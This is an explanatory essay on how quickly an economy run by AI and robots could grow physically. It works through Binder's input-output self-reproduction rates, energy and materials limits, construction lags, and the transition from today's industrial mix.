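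These examples show that things that sense and move can copy themselves quickly, but not that anything could rebuild an industrial economy that quickly. A fruit fly makes only fruit flies, whereas a useful replicator has to make the machines that make everything else.

Animals also take less energy to build than machines because they eat compounds that other organisms have already made. One commenter estimated that industrial equipment takes about 100 megajoules of energy per kilogram to make and runs on 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. At those rates, equipment needs between four months and three years to process enough energy to make its own mass. A kilogram of animal takes only about 1 megajoule to build, or just over a day at 10 watts per kilogram.

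Davidson replied that duckweed makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles in days, which is a good counterexample to the idea that fast replicators need ready-made food. But duckweed is almost all leaf, and it takes carbon from the air and minerals from water, while industry has to extract metals from rock. The biological comparisons are therefore better evidence for very fast growth in something like engineered organisms than in steel robots.

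The note originally called days or weeks an upper bound on speed. Davidson withdrew the phrase after a commenter asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design. Engineers might build machines that reproduce faster than fruit flies, or they might find that nothing so fast can do industrial work. Davidson and MacAskill later discussed the case for weekly doublings in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

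The economy might also run out of room to grow before it got that fast. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 humanoids that use as much energy as people do. That is a billion times as many as companies have made so far. If cost halves every three doublings, a billionfold increase would cut the doubling time from a year to about nine hours.

But this starts from today's tiny number of humanoids, and the rest of industry has much less room to grow. If total energy use can rise about 3,000-fold, the same learning rate cuts the doubling time to about three and a half weeks. If each halving takes five doublings instead, the doubling time falls only to two and a half months. So weekly doublings on Earth would require robots and factories to get cheaper faster than in the middle estimate, or a different kind of technology.

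### Energy and materials

Commenters raised a more immediate physical limit. A solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, and one commenter argued that a solar-powered factory could therefore never copy itself in less than a year. The limit is slightly looser, because new panels can help make the next ones. If panels take one year to generate that energy, and all their output goes into making more panels, their number can double every eight months. If half the output goes into everything else, doubling takes 1.4 years, or 5.5 years for panels that take four years. Adding batteries would make doubling take longer.

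Another commenter replied that duckweed shows there is no physical reason for payback to take a year. That applies to distant technology, but the first doublings would use panels much like today's. Existing power stations could supply much of the energy at first, so solar payback matters more as growth continues. Better panels would shorten the payback time, but *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* argues that the mass of the material and the energy needed to produce each kilogram set a floor on it.

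New mines also take a long time to open. One critic cited more than a decade from exploration to a feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. Davidson answered that a three-year construction time doesn't require a three-year doubling time. The number of robots could double every year if miners opened enough mines in each three-year cycle to expand capacity eightfold. He added that mines cost much less than other manufacturing capital, so an economy could afford to spend more on them. This works if builders start early and know where the ore is. It doesn't shorten the decade of exploration, though miners might begin with deposits that companies have already mapped but considered too expensive to mine.

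Davidson and Hadshar expect materials to matter less than energy, because past economies found new deposits and substitutes whenever a resource ran short. Copper could be an exception. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that generating 100 times today's energy with current solar panels would take 20 billion tons of copper, three times the roughly 6.6 billion tons in known and estimated deposits. Much more copper lies in poorer rock, and engineers may find alternatives. One commenter thought that, given history, a serious resource bottleneck would be surprising during the next tenfold growth in the economy, but less so during the next thousandfold.

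## The fastest growth that present production methods allow

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) calculates how fast an economy could grow if it also had to reproduce the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply its factories. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work and that no other technology improves. On those assumptions, an economy that uses American production methods and reinvests everything could double about every year. If people consumed much of the output, it would double about every two years.

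### What every industry buys

An input-output table records what each industry buys from all the others. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the tables take so long to compile that the latest detailed set covers 2017.

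Binder combines data on the purchases of 398 industries with data on each industry's buildings and equipment and how quickly these wear out. He also counts the roads, water systems and public power utilities that industry relies on, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

Every good must then satisfy a material balance:

output = inputs to other production + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + consumption + exports

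Binder sets exports to zero and, to begin with, consumption too. If all industries grow at the same rate g, the balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of every industry's output. The table A gives the inputs each industry uses up per unit of output, B gives the capital it has to hold, and D gives the capital it has to replace each year. The equation has solutions only for certain values of g, called eigenvalues, each with its own mix of industries. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that one of these mixes has positive output in every industry. The value of g for that mix is the self-reproduction rate, and no economy using the same methods can sustain faster growth. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in the 1930s, and an English translation of his paper appeared in 1945.

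### A two-sector economy

Suppose an economy makes only machines and materials, and needs no workers. Making one unit of machines uses up 0.4 units of materials, and making one unit of materials uses up 0.2 units of materials. To produce one unit a year, the machine industry needs a stock of one unit of machines and the materials industry needs 1.5 units. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

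Making 100 machines a year uses 40 units of materials. Materials production consumes a fifth of its own output, so it has to make 50 units to leave 40. The machine industry needs 100 machines for this and the materials industry needs 75, for a total of 175. Of the 100 new machines, 17.5 replace worn-out ones and 82.5 are left for expansion. Growth is therefore 82.5 ÷ 175, or about 47% a year, and the economy doubles in about 1.5 years.

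The growth rate depends heavily on how many hours the machines run. If they ran twice as long each week, the economy would need only 87.5 of them for the same output. Growth would rise to 104% if machines wear out with age rather than use, or to 94% if doubling their hours makes them wear out twice as fast. Material inputs would stay the same in either case, because a ton of steel takes the same amount of ore however many hours the mill runs.

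### The American economy, step by step

Binder's tables give growth of 61% a year if labour is free and factories keep their current hours. Each row below adds one more complication to the rows above it.

| | Current hours | Round the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 61% | 85% | 138% |
| Robots and computing power have a cost | 56% | 79% | 126% |
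| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 51% | 70% | 120% |
| New capital takes time to start work | 45% | 59% | 95% |
| People consume some of the output | 23% | 32% | 57% |

The middle column uses what managers told the Census Bureau their plants could produce in a national emergency, so it allows for maintenance and tool changes. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between this column and the last, because robots might do maintenance faster than people, but hot equipment would still have to cool. The economy doubles in 1.2 years at 59% and in 2.2 years at 32%.

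These rates describe physical output. Binder doesn't convert them into GDP because goods that machines make in ever larger amounts would become very cheap, and the prices used to calculate GDP would no longer be meaningful.

The mix of industries would also be very different. Construction would grow from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. The economy doesn't make enough machinery and metal today to switch to this mix immediately, as Binder explains in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

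### How far to trust the tables

The entries are in dollars, and full automation would change prices enormously, but price changes alone don't affect the calculated growth rate. In the two-sector economy, suppose machines and materials both cost a dollar a unit, and then materials double in price. A dollar's worth of machines now uses 80 cents of materials instead of 40, but a dollar's worth of materials needs only half as many machines. Growth is still 47% because each unit of output requires the same physical inputs as before.

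Averaging is a bigger problem, because Binder has capital data for only about 70 broad industries and has to give each of his 398 detailed industries the average for its group. When he repeated the free-labour calculation with international data on 45 sectors, the American rate came out at 54% instead of 61%, and he thinks the coarser averages explain the gap. Coarse data may therefore make overall growth look slower, but they can also hide a slow industry inside a faster group. Binder accepts that he may be missing a bottleneck in semiconductors for this reason.

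The international data suggest that the result isn't peculiar to the United States. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose figures look unreliable, rates range from 39% in Germany to 68% in France and average 54%.

Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, assuming that American industries, using American methods, make the goods the country now imports. Excluding outside trade is correct for the world as a whole, but for one country it could make the growth estimate too low or too high. The country could buy scarce machine tools abroad and grow faster for a time, or it could lack industries that the tables presuppose.

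A reader who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder raised a different objection, that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but tell us very little about how likely it is. That is fair, and Binder's own position is close to it. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He allows that they may be right, and the tables can't show whether full automation will happen.

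### Why robots and chips cost so little

In the fast-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. The 2017 tables have no usable entries for these industries, so Binder builds them from other industries. He assumes that a robot maker buys the same inputs as a blend of machinery, electronics, vehicle and electrical equipment makers, and assembles the robots in a plant similar to a car plant.

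He assumes that mass production brings the price of a robot body down to $30,000, less than a third of the $100,000 in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. The robot works nearly every hour of the year and so replaces about four employees, which puts the price at $7,500 per worker replaced.

Computing power adds about $3,300 per worker. An eight-chip server, with its share of the building, cooling and power supply, costs $425,000 and performs about 3 × 10^16 operations a second. Binder uses the same estimate of the brain as Erdil and Besiroglu, 10^15 operations a second, and his price per brain comes to about $14,000, close to their $15,000. The difference is that an employee works only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so Binder has each server replace 130 workers rather than 30. (He says the server pays for itself in about a week. With workers at $70,000 a year it would take two and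 a half weeks, which hardly changes the argument.)

The robot and the computing power together come to nearly $11,000 per worker. Binder's $34 trillion of capital is about $190,000 for each of the 180 million American workers that Erdil and Besiroglu count, so automation adds only about 6% to the capital that the economy has to reproduce.

If robots and computing power cost ten times as much, they would add more than half, and growth would fall from 56% to 33% at current hours and from 79% to 46% with factories running round the clock. Binder writes in his essay that a tenfold increase wouldn't affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with his own tables. In the round-the-clock case, doubling would take 18 months instead of ten and a half, which is a significant difference, though growth would still be explosive.

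Computing power is the more uncertain of the two costs. Binder takes his figure from a study by Joseph Carlsmith, whose plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude. The two-sector economy roughly shows what happens if AI workers need more computing power than Binder assumes. The next table adds the cost of robots and data centres to that economy's machine stock, in the same proportion as for the American economy.

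| Computing power per worker | Data-centre cost per worker | Growth in the two-sector economy |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's central figure | $3,300 | 44% |
| 10 times as much | $33,000 | 37% |
| 100 times as much | $330,000 | 11% |
| 1,000 times as much | $3.3 million | none, the economy shrinks |

The lower rows are somewhat generous, because chips wear out or become obsolete faster than the 10% a year that the example allows.

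Slow algorithmic progress could therefore matter a great deal. Binder agrees that if computing cost 1,000 times more, growth could be much slower, but he expects the problem to be short-lived because the cost of running AI keeps falling. This assumes continued progress in chips or software, which the rest of his calculation does not. Also, an AI worker that needs $3.3 million of hardware wouldn't compete with a person paid $70,000 a year, so full automation wouldn't have arrived yet. At costs like these, slow algorithmic progress would mainly delay the start of fast growth.

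### Waiting for new capital

Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing. At today's interest rates this matters little, since a two-year wait at 5% adds only about 10% to the cost of capital, and the measured capital figures already include it. The delay matters much more in an economy growing at 80% a year, where the same steel could have been part of a capital stock that more than quadrupled in those two years.

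Binder handles this by increasing the capital that each good ties up according to how long it waits. Since waiting costs more when growth is faster, he has to solve for the growth rate and the cost of waiting together. In the two-sector economy, a six-month wait before each new machine starts work cuts growth from 47% to 37%. For the United States, with factories running round the clock, the effect depends on two waiting times:

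| Average wait for equipment | No wait for buildings | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 68% | 60% | 49% |
| 3 months | 70% | 63% | 57% | 47% |
| 6 months | 64% | 58% | 54% | 46% |

The average wait between installing materials and finishing a building is about half the construction time, because builders install some materials just before they finish. The 59% in the step-by-step table assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which corresponds to about a year of construction. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish most structures in three to six months.

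Growth stays above 45% even in the two-year column, which corresponds to four-year construction projects. Delay has a smaller effect when growth is slower, so each extra month reduces growth by less than the one before.

### Metals, oil and electricity

Metal mining has little effect on the growth rate. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much capital per ton, growth would fall only from 79% to 75%, because metal ores account for a small part of what the economy builds.

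Copper is the most constraining of the common metals. People have mined about 800 million tons of it, and nearly all of that is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining about as much again. The marginal ore grade would fall from about 0.5% copper to 0.37%, so mines would have to dig up more rock and use about 1.4 times the capital for each ton of metal. For an economy ten times today's size, the grade falls to about 0.15% and the capital needed per ton rises 3.3-fold. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Before that point, much of the wiring could switch to aluminium, whose cables need about 1.6 times the cross-section but weigh half as much. Iron, which the growing economy needs far more of, has no comparable barrier.

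Oil is a much tighter limit. About 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable, roughly half the original total. Binder estimates that building today's capital stock took about 500 billion barrels and that doubling it would take 700 to 1,000 billion, counting the fuel that transport and industry burn during construction. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than is left. If the machine economy doubled every year, it would reach this limit soon after matching the present economy in size.

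Gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large, and coal one many times larger, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Binder therefore also calculates growth rates for economies that run entirely on electricity from a single source. He assumes projected costs for 2030 and factories running round the clock:

| Energy source | Growth before lags and consumption |
|---|---|
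| Fossil fuels, today's costs | 79% |
| Solar, no storage | 68% |
| Wind, no storage | 65% |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing 5 times the capital | 58% |
| Nuclear | 50% |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 45% |

The rows with the best results for renewables leave out the storage that factories would need to run all night, and four hours of battery storage would not last the night.

One weakness of the 59% and 32% figures is that they allow for depletion and the switch away from fossil fuels by doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel extraction. That lowers growth only to 70%, while nuclear power or solar with batteries lowers it to 50% or less. If the same lags and consumption apply, growth is then between 20% and 23% a year, with a doubling time of three to three and a half years. That is very fast by historical standards but below the usual 30% threshold for explosive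 growth. An economy that burned gas and coal could grow faster for several doublings.

### How much people consume

The rates before the last step assume that nobody consumes anything. To relax this, Binder uses the Ramsey model, in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. The best growth rate is then

growth = (self-reproduction rate − discount rate) ÷ θ

The discount rate measures how much less the planner values wellbeing a year from now than wellbeing today. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When θ is 1.5, each doubling of consumption makes a further dollar worth 65% less. The drop from 59% to 32% in the final row of the step-by-step table matches a θ of about 1.5 and a discount rate of about 10%.

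Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists in which the average θ was 1.35, which would give growth of 36%. He also points out that the discount rate could be much higher if people feared war or some other catastrophe. With a discount rate of 30% a year and a θ of 1.5, growth would fall to 19%.

Countries and companies may not behave as a planner would. Binder argues that competition would push them to save more. If two equal countries could both grow at 80%, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have twice the output after two years. The argument is strongest for military rivals. But if people kept consuming four fifths of output, as they do now, growth would fall from 59% to about 12%, and output would double every six years.

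Binder's essay gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. This corresponds to about half the growth rate calculated without lags. Halving the 59% rate, which includes lags, gives a doubling time of 28 months.

### Production designed for machines

Present factories suit an economy with expensive workers and cheap capital. Full automation would reverse that, so in a later part of the series Binder lets production methods change, using only techniques that exist now or that American industry used in the past. His central range for growth is 100% to 200% a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, after accounting for lags but before subtracting consumption.

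Some of the gain comes from removing things that only people need, such as offices, driver's cabs, payroll departments and staff lunches. Binder is most confident about this change, which brings growth to 88% if robot crews also shorten construction. AI managers could also bring average factories closer to the best ones. Among American manufacturers, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, though Binder estimates that better management, research and software could eliminate only about a third of the spread.

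Equipment would also become less durable. A company that pays 5% interest has good reason to buy a machine that lasts 30 years. But if the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger when that machine wears out, and the machine's output will be tiny relative to the economy for nearly all of its life. A cheaper machine that lasts three years is the better investment, which is why Binder told Forethought that a fast-growing economy favors disposable infrastructure.

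Robot labour would cost only about 8% of a human wage, so companies could also use more workers and less machinery. All four changes together give growth of 128%, or 141% if equipment can become as cheap and short-lived as engineering allows. The engineering limits are uncertain because Anthropic's AI model Claude estimated them part by part without measured data.

The self-reproduction rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with machines as wages rose and now need more capital for each unit of output. With robot workers, a 1947 steel mill with fifty staff and little machinery might be a better design than a modern one with five staff and a lot of machinery. Binder identified 97 goods that he could compare across the years and used a computer to select the cheapest production method for each from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987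 and 2017. Growth reached 112% when he limited the choice to goods he could compare in physical units, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, and excluded what only people need. It reached 169% to 184% when he included all 97 goods and assumed better management and shorter-lived equipment.

These higher figures are less certain because they rely on seventy-year-old data and combine several uncertain gains. Lags also cancel out a larger share of any improvement as growth speeds up. With a half-year lag, a machine stock that could otherwise grow at 50% a year grows at 41%, while potential growth of 200% falls to 113% and 800% falls to 240%. Consumption lowers growth further. Under the same savings rule as before, it reduces 128% to 79%, a doubling time of just under 11 months.

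### The energy limit

An energy system must run for some time before it has produced as much energy as was used to build it. This time limits how fast the whole economy can grow, even if nothing else does. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the limit for present technology and for a solar power system that Binder designed for fast growth.

With today's mix of fuels, and without the buildings and services that only people need, the economy could grow at 115% a year before accounting for lags. If it ran on electricity from present-day solar panels, the rate would fall to 48%. Power stations would then take 1.6 years to pay for their own replacement, while steelworks would take under three weeks.

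Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors, but Binder's design lasts only one year. It uses light-absorbing layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, protective films, iron-air batteries, and power lines that carry the electricity 1,000 kilometres. The whole system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it, or about three days if factories made every material with the least energy that thermodynamics allows. Factories can't reach that minimum in practice, but the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice as much energy.

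The ten days don't include the energy needed to build the factories. In a slow economy a smelter runs for decades, so each panel carries a tiny share of the energy that went into it. When the economy doubles every few weeks, most smelters are only weeks old and have made few panels. Binder's figures give

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × growth rate per day

The growth rate is one divided by the payback time. Solving for the two together gives growth of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days instead of every seven. The time needed to process materials and build factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days. For his other designs, with and without batteries and long power lines, the shortest possible doubling time is between 9 and 23 days.

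Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the thin panels need, would run out at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings above the world's present power use. But seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other panel chemistries might avoid caesium. Tin would run short at around 1,000 terawatts.

Nobody has built such a system, and its perovskite solar cells aren't yet in large-scale production. Even if it worked, the whole economy wouldn't double in two weeks. When Binder makes energy free in the present-day tables, growth rises only from 115% to about 150%, because machine tools and steel then limit it. He thinks robots, vehicles and silicon chips could be even harder to speed up, since they need much longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, and their limits are harder to work out from basic physics.

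## The years between full automation and fast growth

An economy can grow at its self-reproduction rate only if it has the right mix of industries, and today's American economy makes far too little machinery and metal. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out how long shifting to that mix would take if AI and robots could do every job from the start and production methods stayed as they are. He uses the output of electricity and other utilities as a proxy for the size of the economy, and finds that it would take about four years to double.

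### The same machines in the wrong industries

An economy's growth rate depends partly on what its machines make. The two-sector economy from the last section has 175 machines, of which 100 make machines and 75 make materials, and it grows by 47% a year. If 144 of the 175 made consumer goods instead, 31 would be left to make machines and their materials. Assuming for simplicity that consumer goods use no materials, those 31 could make 17.5 new machines a year, just enough to replace the ones that wear out. The economy would then stop growing, even though it had as many machines as before and used the same methods.

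The model economy can reach fast growth without cutting consumption if the plants that make machines and materials run for twice as many hours. They then produce 35 machines a year, and the 17.5 left after replacement are used to expand machine-making. At first, machine-making grows at 57% a year while the total stock grows at only 10%. The total stock takes 2.3 years to double and then one year to double again, and later doublings approach eight months. Binder's results for the real economy also show a slow first doubling and much faster ones after it.

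### Seeding an automated sector

Binder starts with a simpler model that ignores the mix. Investors divert a fixed share of the economy's output into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. The sector's capital, K, then grows according to

yearly increase in K = g × K + s × Y

Here g is the self-reproduction rate, Y is the yearly output of the existing economy, which stays constant, and s is the share that investors divert. If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

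K = (s × Y ÷ g) × (e^(g × t) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output takes v dollars of capital, that happens when K reaches v × Y, so

years to the first doubling = ln(1 + g × v ÷ s) ÷ g

Binder sets v at 3, roughly the current US capital-output ratio. About 13% of US output goes into private physical capital such as buildings and equipment, and he takes that as a rough upper limit for s.

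| Share of output diverted | g = 30% | g = 60% | g = 120% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |

In the middle column, cutting investment 130-fold delays fast growth by only eight years. Halving investment halves the size of the automated sector at every later date, so the sector reaches any given size one doubling time later, or 14 months when g is 60%. A 130-fold cut is about seven halvings, and seven times 14 months is about eight years. The growth rate has a larger effect because it sets the length of every doubling.

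A growth rate of 60% is inconsistent with a ratio of 3, because a sector that needs $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly output can't grow faster than 33% a year, even if it reinvests everything. The ratio is so high because it includes houses, shops and offices, which an automated industrial sector wouldn't build. A sector growing at 60% needs only about $1.67 of capital per dollar of net output, and with that figure the first doubling takes 3.6 years at a 13% share. But diverting the whole 13% would leave nothing to replace worn-out equipment in the old economy. If half of it must replace that equipment, the first doubling takes about a year longer, so the two corrections roughly cancel.

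A more serious weakness is that, in the formula, investors can turn any dollar of output into whatever the automated sector needs. In reality, if they want ten times as many machine tools as the country makes, spending more won't be enough to get them.

### Planning the changeover industry by industry

Binder's full model divides the American economy into 71 industries and imagines a planner who decides how each should expand. At every moment, the planner chooses how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capital to build for it. The planner can leave a factory idle, but has to respect four limits:

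- No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows.
- Each industry's output has to cover what other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out capital, new capital and consumption.
- Gross investment can't be negative, so the planner can't turn a finished factory back into steel and concrete.
- Consumption of every good stays at least at today's level.

Net exports also stay fixed, so existing trade continues but all additional production comes from American factories and stays in the country.

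The planner needs a goal, such as maximizing the output of electricity or shoes. Over a long enough period, the choice of goal hardly matters. This follows from the turnpike theorem, which the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow set out in 1958. Just as a driver on a long trip should join the motorway early and leave it near the destination, wherever that is, a planner who wants shoes in ten years should first build machinery, steelworks and power stations, use them to build more, and switch to shoe factories near the end. Growing ten percentage points faster for ten years makes an economy 2.7 times as large as it would otherwise be, which easily makes up for the delay in building shoe factories. Over two or three years the extra growth might not make up for it, and the choice of goal would then matter.

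Binder has the planner maximise the final size of the economy in its fastest-growing mix. He uses 71 industries instead of the 398 in the first part because the larger problem takes too long to solve. The coarser data lower the maximum growth rate from 56% to 53% at current working hours and from 79% to 71% with factories running round the clock.

### How long electricity takes to double

Industries in this economy grow at very different speeds, so there is no single date when the economy doubles. Machinery and metals double within months, since America now makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth. They are already a large part of the economy, so the planner has less spare output to redirect, and power stations take a lot of capital to build.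 Binder uses utilities to measure the economy's overall size because all production needs energy.

| Years until utilities reach | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing power at Binder's prices, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| The same prices, round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

By the third doubling, the economy is growing at close to its maximum rate. In the round-the-clock case, that doubling takes 1.1 years, and the lower limit is just under one year.

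At the round-the-clock growth rate of 71%, the seeding formula gives four years, much longer than the planner's 2.4. The planner gets more from existing factories on the first day and can invest more than 13% of output. Because consumption stays flat, nearly all additional output becomes investment, and the saving rate passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder points out that no real economy would hold consumption flat for that long.

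These times also assume that the country keeps building power stations the way it did in 2017, when it relied mainly on gas and coal. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly. Its first doubling of electricity might not be enough, because electricity would also have to replace the oil and gas that now run trucks and furnaces.

### Construction lags and saving

In the table above, a new factory starts work as soon as the economy has produced its parts. Binder then adds a construction lag to every investment and limits how much of its output the economy saves. With round-the-clock operation, utilities take this long to reach twice and four times their present output:

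| Saving rate | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| As high as possible | 2.4 and 3.8 years | 4.1 and 6.0 years | 5.6 and 7.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 and 4.5 years | 4.3 and 6.6 years | 5.8 and 8.4 years |
| 30% | 3.8 and 6.6 years | 5.3 and 8.5 years | 6.7 and over 10 years |

With a half-year lag and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Binder gives similar figures, four years and then two, in his essay for general readers.

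Each extra month of lag delays the first doubling by more than three months. This makes sense if the economy has to build in stages, because the lag recurs at each stage. New machine-tool plants would supply new steelworks and turbine plants, which would then supply the power stations.

A half-year lag corresponds to buildings that take about a year to finish, which is ambitious but not absurd. However, this version of the model gives every industry the same lag, and a power station probably takes longer to build than a machine shop. Because Binder measures the doubling of the power industry, the one-year column may be the better guide for electricity.

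The model also overstates the delay caused by lags because it starts with nothing under construction. With a half-year lag, no new capital arrives in the first six months. In a real economy, builders would be finishing factories and power stations they had begun earlier.

Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the first doubling, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand fast enough to use the extra money. At a saving rate of 20%, close to what America invests now, utilities take just under six years to double even without any lag. Consumers wait longer for improvements if the economy saves more, but within a few years they consume more at saving rates of 60 to 80% than at low rates, and far more by the eighth year.

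Binder also models consumption growing at a steady rate. Several industries already devote their whole surplus to consumers, so he gives the economy a year to build capacity before consumption starts to grow. Saving rates of 40 to 50% in the early years are then enough for a rapid transition. He doesn't predict which saving rate people would choose, but attractive new products, for example, would tempt them to save less.

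### Robots and existing buildings

In the round-the-clock case, the number of robots rises from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. After that it doubles about once a year. Binder considers the early growth broadly comparable to Epoch AI's separate estimates of robot supply, apart from a delay while the first robot factories open.

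At his price of $30,000, 20 million robots would cost $600 billion, less than 2% of the $34 trillion of industrial capital in the first part of the series. At $100,000 each, they would cost $2 trillion, or about 6%. So even fairly expensive robots would be a small part of what the economy has to build, and energy and raw materials limit its growth more.

The model assumes factories run round the clock from the first day, but night shifts would be harder to staff at the start, when there are hardly any robots. Binder thinks more people might take factory jobs during the boom, which would help, but employers would have to find and train them. Utilities take 4.3 years to double at current hours and 2.4 years round the clock, so a slow start to night work could add as much as two years.

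America also has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in industries that a fast-growing economy would need less of. Binder tests whether the planner could save time by dismantling some of these assets and reusing the parts. Even recovering an unrealistically high share of their value saves a few months at most. People are still using most of these assets, and the largest surplus is in housing, which is little use for building factories. Asking people to put off buying cars and other durable goods also has a negligible effect, because they make up less than 2% of consumption.

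### A market in place of the planner

No planner would direct a real boom. In Binder's account, investors realise that an automated factory costs little more than an ordinary one and needs no workers, so they outbid everyone else for machinery and construction crews. The prices of physical goods rise at first, which makes it worthwhile to restart idle factories.

Companies could steer investment in roughly the right direction, but probably more slowly than a planner who knows years ahead which industries will run short. The planner orders new machine-tool plants before anyone needs their output, while companies often wait for customers before they build. If they all waited a year, the transition would start a year late, and shortages along the way could add more delay.

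Unlike the planner, a market also doesn't guarantee that consumption never falls. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* worried that robots would push wages down while the boom pushed up the cost of energy and materials. Interest rates could also rise, leaving people who had lost good jobs unable to refinance their debts. Many people could then afford less even if the total supply of consumer goods stayed constant. Governments might tax or restrict the boom to protect them, and Binder's transition times don't account for that.

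Full automation on the first day is another favorable assumption, since AI able to do every job wouldn't immediately be at work in every mine and foundry. Binder calls a few years of such delay a rounding error, because nobody knows whether this kind of AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for estimating when the economy will be twice as large, but the delay matters more for how much warning people would get after the AI arrives, because three extra years would nearly double a four-year transition.

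### A head start before full automation

Binder starts from the economy of 2017, which had almost no automated industry. By the time AI can do every job, companies will probably have built a good deal of such industry. The seeding formula shows roughly how much that would help. If g is 60% and the automated sector starts with capital worth a tenth of the country's yearly output, the first doubling takes 3.9 years instead of 4.5 when investors divert 13% of output, and 5.6 years instead of 12.5 when they divert only 0.1%. Starting capital worth half a year's output would cut the 4.5 years to 2.5.

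If algorithms improve slowly, this head start could be larger, because full automation would arrive later and companies would have more time to build chip factories, power stations and robots for the jobs that AI can already do. Part of the transition would then happen before full automation. The tenfold rise in physical output that *The Industrial Explosion* predicts from AI directing human workers would have a similar effect, at least if much of the extra output were machinery.

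Slow algorithmic progress could also delay growth, because AI workers may need more computing power. At Binder's prices, the first doubling takes only 0.2 years longer than it would if labour were free. But if robots and computing power cost ten times as much, maximum growth falls from 79% to 46%, and the first doubling in the seeding formula takes 5.3 years instead of 3.7. The real delay could be longer, since the economy would need ten times as many chips when it had the fewest factories to make them.

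The transition also depends on a country's starting mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* has no reliable data for China, but Binder told a reader that he would expect somewhat faster growth there because production uses more labour. A country that already makes a lot of machinery and metal would also have less rebuilding to do. America could shorten its transition by importing machine tools, as long as other countries weren't trying to buy the same ones. The assumption of a fixed trade balance excludes this possibility.

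Better production methods would also help, but less in the early years than later. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that redesigning production for machines would roughly double the maximum growth rate. In the seeding formula, doubling g from 60% to 120% shortens the first doubling by only about 40%, from 4.5 years to 2.8. Even that assumes the new designs are in use from the start, when in fact existing factories would have to build the first redesigned ones.

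Semiconductors could lengthen the transition in a way that the transition model doesn't capture. The model has only 71 industries and groups chip factories with makers of much simpler electronics, so its chip production can expand as easily as the average for the group. One commenter argued that leading-edge chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year, because the industry is so complex and its lead times so long that more money may not speed it up. Binder (posting as djbinder) replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that builders can make up for long lead times by starting more capacity at once. His reply was mainly about how fast an economy with the right equipment could grow, which he distinguished from how fast today's economy could get there. He also doubted that chips would hold up the transition, but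 hadn't investigated this in detail.

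## How fast chip and robot factories can be built

The growth models mostly assume that an economy able to pay for more robots and chips can get them. In 2026, companies made very few humanoid robots, but they built them largely from parts that other industries already used in huge numbers. Although companies made millions of AI chips that year, every advanced chip depended on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

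### Robot output in 2025

In a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many robots companies made in 2025 and how quickly output had been doubling since 2022:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
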